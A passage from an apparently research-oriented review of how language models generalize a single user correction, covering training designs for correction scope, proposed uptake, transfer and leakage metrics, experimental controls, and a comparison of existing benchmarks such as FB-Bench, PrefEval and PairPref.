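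Luo and colleagues had to remove comments about length to keep training stable. When favourable comments praised concise answers, the model wrote shorter answers, received more praise for being concise, and trained on those answers, so its answers kept shrinking. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, wrote all the comments. The experiments show that a model can connect a comment with the features of an answer, which it would need to do to recognize the same fault elsewhere. But each comment concerned a single answer, so the experiments do not show that the model applies a comment on one answer to later answers.

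Real users' feedback is harder to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took conversations from two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat, in which a user had been dissatisfied with an answer. They had GPT-4o-mini write a better one, either from the original request alone or from the request and the user's complaint, and trained two small models on the results. They then compared scores after training on the two kinds of answers, using MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench, which uses longer and more detailed requests from real users.

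| Conversations and model | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna-7B | 6.53 / 6.68 | 28.7 / 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral-7B | 5.87 / 5.86 | 49.0 / 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna-7B | 6.38 / 6.86 | 28.0 / 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral-7B | 5.77 / 6.32 | 51.7 / 31.8 |

Using the complaint helped in three of four cases on MT-Bench and hurt in all four on WildBench. Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that training a model to guess at unstated wishes may make it follow detailed instructions less closely. This looks like a problem of scope, because the training paired the improved answer with the user's first request and left out the later complaint. If one user had asked for more detail, the model learned to give more detail to anyone with a similar request, including people who had already said exactly what they wanted.

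In their survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn that models trained to act on written criticism may also learn to follow it when it is wrong. Klissarov and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own method. Their teacher had the solution, so the student was nearly always right to follow its suggestions. A model trained only this way would have little practice rejecting a mistaken correction or recognizing that a sound one doesn't apply to the next case.

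### Practice at finding rules

Developers could also train models to infer categories without using corrections. Chan and colleagues found in 2022 that a small model followed rules in context after training on sequences that required a rule. Some current training sets contain similar exercises in ordinary language. *GoLongRL* (Lv, Mei and colleagues, 2026) presents about 23,000 problems for reinforcement learning on long texts. In one type, the model has to work out a rule from a few examples scattered through irrelevant text, then apply it to a new case. This resembles a long conversation in which a user has corrected "color" near the start and "center" much later.

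Training on a sample of 8,000 problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on six long-text tests from 53.0 to 62.2. But rule-finding was only one of many kinds of exercise in the training, and none of the six tests measures it separately. More than half of the total gain came from a single test of memory for earlier parts of a conversation. Lv and colleagues had noticed that this score was lagging and added exercises to improve it, after which it rose from 40.7 to 67.5. This suggests that exercises aimed at a particular weakness can work much better than more data in general, so a developer who wants models to judge how widely a correction applies should probably train them on that skill directly.

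### A training set for scope

Such a training set could combine the multi-turn conversations that Klissarov and Cook used with the near misses from C3PO. In each example, a user would correct one item in a draft. The model would then revise the rest or write something new, and its reward would depend on items the user hadn't mentioned. Some of these would belong to the same category as the corrected item and others would only resemble it, so the model couldn't earn the full reward by always generalizing or never generalizing.

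The same correction should also have different scopes in different training examples. Otherwise the model could memorize that a correction to "colour" means British spelling throughout and ignore everything else the user said.

| What the user adds after correcting "color" | Should change | Should stay |
|---|---|---|
| "Our readers are in Leeds." | "harbor", "center", "organize" | the CSS, the American critic's quotation |
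| "We follow Oxford University Press." | "harbor", "center" | "organize", the CSS, the American critic's quotation |
| "That sentence quotes a British architect." | other American spellings in the architect's words | "harbor" and "center" in the article's own prose |

Here "organize" and "harbor" each change in one example and stay the same in another, so the model has to use the reason to get them right. The set would need similar groups for formatting, tone, code and permission to skip a check, since a model trained only on spelling examples might learn only about spelling. The gains in other subjects after training on mathematics are some reason to hope that judging scope would carry over too, but those experiments didn't measure it.

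When the user adds nothing, the proportions in the training set determine what the model learns to do. Let p be the share of users in the training set who want the word changed. Suppose the reward penalizes an unwanted change four times as heavily as a missed one, as in the earlier example, so that the threshold u / (u + m) is 80%. A model would learn to leave "organize" alone if p were 70% and to change it if p were 90%. The proportions would in effect serve as the prior in the Bayesian account, so a developer who made them up would be making up the prior. If the model were allowed to ask, with a small penalty for each question, it could avoid guessing when p is close to the threshold.

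The proportions should therefore come from real users. Developers could ask people who have just corrected a draft which other items they would change. They could collect far more examples by recording whether users undo the model's changes, but users may leave a change alone because they didn't notice it. Counting all of those changes as approved would train the model to overreach where users are least likely to look.

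## How to measure generalization from a correction

To decide between these views, a test has to give a model one correction and then check several kinds of item that the user didn't mention. The researchers must also settle the user's wishes in advance, because otherwise they can't judge whether changing "harbor" was right. Suppose the user wants British spelling in the article's own prose, but not in code, quotations or names. The researchers give the model only its own draft and the user's message about the facade sentence, "'color' should be 'colour'".

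### Five kinds of item

| Item | Examples | What this user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Same item | "color" in the facade sentence | Change |
| Close member | "harbor" and "flavor" in the prose | Change |
| Distant member | "gray", "center" and "organize" in the prose | Change |
| Near miss | the CSS property `color`, "honor" in the American critic's quotation, "World Trade Center" | Leave |
| Unrelated item | the tower's height, a sentence about the lifts | Leave |

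Close members share the -our pattern with the corrected word, and distant members share only the wider category. Counting them separately shows how far the model extended the correction. It also helps show whether the model is applying a rule, since a model that changes the CSS but leaves "gray" is probably going by how the words look. The unrelated items show whether the model rewrites sentences nobody complained about.

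The model can encounter these items when revising the old draft or when writing something new, such as a paragraph about the waterfront. When revising, it may simply copy the American spellings already in its context. In new text, it may write "port" instead of "harbour", so the test should count only paragraphs that contain a relevant word in either spelling. A large difference in results between the two tasks would suggest that copying is part of the problem.

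Each request for new text should go to a separate copy of the conversation. Otherwise, a model that writes "harbour" in its first answer has a second example of British spelling in its context when it writes the next one.

### Scoring transfer and leakage

Uptake is the share of trials in which the model obeys the correction on the corrected item itself. Transfer takes three measurements, all on category members the user didn't mention. Let p be the rate of compliance after the correction, b the rate without any correction, and e the rate when the user states the rule outright ("Use British spelling in the prose, but leave code, quotations and names alone"). Then

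transfer = (p − b) / (e − b)

Leakage is the rise in the rate at which the model wrongly changes near misses. If that rate is q₀ without the correction and q₁ with it,

leakage = q₁ − q₀

In an invented example, a model uses British spelling for 10% of the other category members without a correction, 50% after one correction, and 90% when the user states the rule. Transfer is (0.50 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.5, so the correction had half the effect of stating the rule. If the error rate on near misses rises from 0.02 to 0.12 after the correction, leakage is 0.10.

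Subtracting b removes what the model would have done without the correction. Dividing by e − b accounts for mistakes the model makes even when it knows the rule. The rule must appear at the same point in the conversation as the correction did, so that it doesn't also serve as a reminder.

The ratio is unreliable when b and e are close. With b at 0.85, e at 0.90 and p at 0.88, transfer is 0.6, although the correction affected only three items in a hundred. Researchers should therefore publish all three rates. Transfer can also exceed 1, because a correction sometimes helps more than a stated rule. The automatically checked rules in the *TellOnce* diagnostic would score 1.6 on this scale.

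Small samples also make these estimates imprecise. With 100 independent trials for each rate in the invented case, the 95% margin of error is about 0.13 for transfer and 0.07 for leakage.

The views predict different scores. If models apply corrections too narrowly, uptake will be high, transfer low and leakage close to zero. If they apply them too broadly, leakage will be high. One model could do both, with low transfer to distant members of the category and high leakage to near misses that look like the corrected word. If the model understands corrections but fails to act on them, e will be low and p will be close to e. A training method that raises only uptake makes the model better at fixing the instance the user corrected, but to improve generalization it has to raise transfer without raising leakage by much.

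### What a single accuracy score hides

Suppose a test has equal numbers of new category members and near misses, and its score is the share of items the model handles correctly. The table compares the model from the invented case with two others that have the same b, e and q₀.

| Invented model | Members changed | Near misses changed | Transfer | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only the corrected word | 10% | 2% | 0 | 0 | 54% |
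| Changes nearly everything | 90% | 82% | 1 | 0.80 | 54% |
| The model above | 50% | 12% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 69% |

The first two models behave in opposite ways but have the same accuracy. Which one scores higher also depends on the mix of items. With four category members for every near miss, the second model would score about 76% and the first about 28%.

In published results, similar overall scores have hidden different behavior. Stephan and colleagues averaged adherence with the absence of overgeneralization, and two ways of prompting a model scored 0.587 and 0.578. The lower-scoring prompt had the model first reason about whether the feedback applied, which cut adherence by two fifths and overgeneralization by half. In *Curbing Error Propagation in Reasoning Agents via Scoped Arithmetic Feedback* (2026), models revised 200 answers and ended with 126 right after ordinary feedback and 125 after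 a restricted version. Ordinary feedback repaired five wrong answers and spoiled three right ones, while the restricted version repaired one and spoiled none. These counts are too small to show which kind of feedback is better.

### Controls

Models would fix some errors even without a correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, researchers planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% of the errors with feedback and 86.3% without it. The much smaller Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9% with feedback and 42.7% without it. Like the repeated attempts in the training experiments, the retry without feedback is a baseline for measuring how much the feedback contributed.

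The retry is also flawed, because the faulty draft is still in the context and may make the model perform worse. *After the Fix* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) therefore uses two baselines. An agent failed a task, received feedback and repaired its work until it passed. An agent then attempted a related task from insurance or consulting. It completed 23 of 100 such tasks when given the full record up to the failure, 67 when the record included the repair, and 42 with no record. Including the repair therefore raised the total by 44 over the first baseline and by 25 over a fresh start. Of the 46 tasks that the agent completed only when the record included the repair, rather than stopping at the failure, it also completed 22 with no record. For the spelling test, b should be measured both in the same conversation without the correction and in a new one.

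Zhang and Lin also found a natural near miss. One agent's record listed full-year discounting, a way of valuing future cash, as approved by the user. The next task specified mid-year discounting, but the agent calculated both versions and submitted the full-year one.

To measure the effect of delay, researchers can put 0, 3 or 30 unrelated exchanges between the correction and the request and keep everything else fixed. *HorizonBench* (2026) similarly varies the length of a conversation separately from how often and how plainly the user expresses a preference. Researchers can also ask the model, in another copy of the conversation, what the user's correction was. Yoon and colleagues ran a check like this and found that all ten of their models could recall every target preference, so forgetting didn't explain the misuse. Researchers also need more than one trial to measure uptake. When Kansal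 and colleagues gave an ordinary agent a task it had already solved once, it succeeded the second time in only 52.4% of cases, compared with 76.9% after self-directed repair.

The wording of the correction should vary, or the result may hold for only one phrase. The planted-error experiments used three versions of each complaint: one gave the fix, one named the problem and one said only that the answer was wrong. *PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents with memory, added vague references, slang and changes of mind to its simulated users' messages. The same additions would make corrections more realistic.

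To test the effect of reasons, the user could follow the correction with nothing, a reason that widens its scope ("Our readers are in Leeds"), a reason that narrows it ("That sentence quotes a British architect") or an irrelevant remark of similar length ("The article goes live on Friday"). Compared with adding nothing, the model should change "harbor" more often after the first reason and less often after the second. If the remark about Friday has the same effect as the Leeds reason, the model is responding to the extra text rather than its meaning.

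A model can recognize British spelling from one word because it is so familiar, so a test of learning also needs categories that the model couldn't have seen in training. Suppose a client's invented house style capitalizes building materials, and the user changes "glass" to "Glass". "Steel" is then a close member of the category, "linoleum" a distant one, and "a glass of water" a near miss. One correction isn't enough to identify this category, since the user might want all nouns capitalized, or just that word, so researchers should add corrections one at a time and plot how transfer grows. They could also reverse the spelling test by giving the model a British draft and a user who wants American spelling. If transfer is much higher toward American spelling, the model is partly reverting to its default.

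A program can score spelling, but a correction about tone needs a judge, and the results depend on what the judge is asked. In the planted-error experiments, a language model compared answers written with and without feedback. When only Gemini's answer with feedback had fixed the error, the judge preferred that answer 54.6% of the time, and only 34% of the time in real conversations. Asking the judge whether an answer had fixed the particular error worked better. On planted errors, its verdicts matched human ones well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). On real conversations, kappa was only 0.24, so a good share of those verdicts need human checking.

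### Whose scope counts as right

The user in this test has definite preferences only because the researchers invented them, which they can do at scale by writing hidden profiles. The simulated users in *TellOnce* have preferences with conditions and exceptions, the agent sees only their corrections, and the researchers freeze what it has learned before the test tasks begin. Every item then has a definite answer, but two profiles can produce the same correction. If seven in ten of the users who would write "'color' should be 'colour'" also want "organize" changed, no model can be right about that word more than 70% of the time without asking. Researchers should compare models with that ceiling rather than with 100%.

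Researchers could instead show people the draft and the correction and ask which other words they would change. Yoon and colleagues had human annotators decide where each preference applied and dropped cases on which people might differ. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases that are hardest for a model to judge. It would be better to base the main scores on the clear cases and report results for the disputed ones separately.

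Graded scoring lets a test include cases that editors disagree about. If 77 of 100 editors would change "organize", the model could score 0.77 for changing it and 0.23 for leaving it. This favors a model that always sides with the majority, since one that changed the word 77% of the time, to match the editors, would average only 0.65. The score also doesn't show whether the model knew that people disagree, so evaluators should record separately whether it asked the user, which may be the best response when editors split evenly.

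User profiles seem the best choice for the main test, because the same correction can then apply to one instance for one user and to the whole category for another. The mix of profiles should reflect what real users want, as it should in a training set.

### What existing benchmarks measure

*FB-Bench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) contains 591 Chinese conversations in which a user reacts to an answer. In some, the answer is faulty and the model has to improve it. In others, the answer is right and the user wrongly challenges it, for example by suggesting that February 2023 had 29 days. GPT-4o scored each reply against a checklist specific to that conversation. Two older models, ERNIE 4.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had almost the same overall scores (69.1 and 68.6), but ERNIE scored 62.4 for fixing errors and 75.9 for standing by correct answers, while Claude scored 69.9 and 67.3.

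The wrongful challenges penalize a model that gives in too easily, but they don't measure leakage, because the model has to judge whether a correction is true, not where a true one applies. FB-Bench measures uptake, since it evaluates only the answer the user has just commented on. The corrections in *AGIBenchmark* (2026) also measure uptake. They update information for an agent's current task, and the tasks are designed so that an agent using the old information fails. Any test of uptake should take the same precaution.

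*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents PrefEval, which tests new requests instead. It pairs 1,000 user preferences with questions whose usual answers would probably violate them. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. This design should keep b low. Each preference comes in three forms: the user states it, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options, or mentions it in passing. Rejecting a suggested dish as "too seafood-heavy" is close to a correction.

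PrefEval puts up to 100,000 tokens of unrelated conversation between the preference and the question. After ten unrelated turns, GPT-4o's restaurant suggestions respected the preference 7% of the time without a reminder to consider what the user had said, and 98% with one. After 300 turns, the figures were 5% and 23%. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, but the reminder is still a useful approximation to e. PrefEval has no near misses, so it wouldn't penalize a model that avoided jazz even when choosing a present for a jazz-loving friend.

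*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) is the closest test to the one described here. It uses 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stay the same, but the preference should guide only one of the two answers. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market. The user can afford hand-poured coffee in the first situation, but has only enough credit for the self-serve urn in the second. Models first chose among four replies, then wrote their own.

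When choosing between replies, Claude Opus 5 picked the one that followed the preference in 76.4% of situations where the preference fitted and 11.5% of those where it didn't. When it wrote its own answers, it applied the preference to both situations in 88.7% of pairs and got both right in 9.3%. In the market example, it told the user to skip the urn and get coffee somewhere else later. Some coffee drinkers might have wanted that, so the low scores may partly reflect the researchers' view of what users want. The gap between choosing and writing is still large enough that a test of corrections should have the model write its own answers.

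Lu and colleagues also ran models without the stored preference, so leakage can be calculated. With partial use counted as half, GPT-6 Astra's written answers used the preference at a rate of 78.3% where it fitted and 67.4% where it didn't. Without the stored preference, both rates were about 11%, so leakage was 0.56. This test can't measure transfer from a correction, because the model receives the preference already stated. The published rates also leave out answers that offered one option in case the preference applied and another in case it didn't, though such an answer might deserve credit after a bare correction.

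The table shows what each test probes. A dash marks a gap.

| Test | What the model receives | Same item | New members | Close and distant counted separately | Near misses | Unrelated items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefuteBench, Yan and colleagues | Correction with its scope stated | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| FB-Bench, Li and colleagues | Correction or false challenge | Yes | – | – | – | – |
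| PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues | Preference, stated or implied | – | Yes | – | – | – |
| C3PO tests, Stephan and colleagues | Feedback with its scope stated | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Memory trap, Liang and colleagues | Memory of an earlier session | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| BenchPreS, Yoon and colleagues | Stored preferences | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| PairPref, Lu and colleagues | Stored preference | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |

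None of these seven tests measures both transfer and leakage after a single correction that doesn't state its scope. The three that include both new members and near misses start from a preference or from feedback that already describes its scope. None of the seven counts close and distant members separately.
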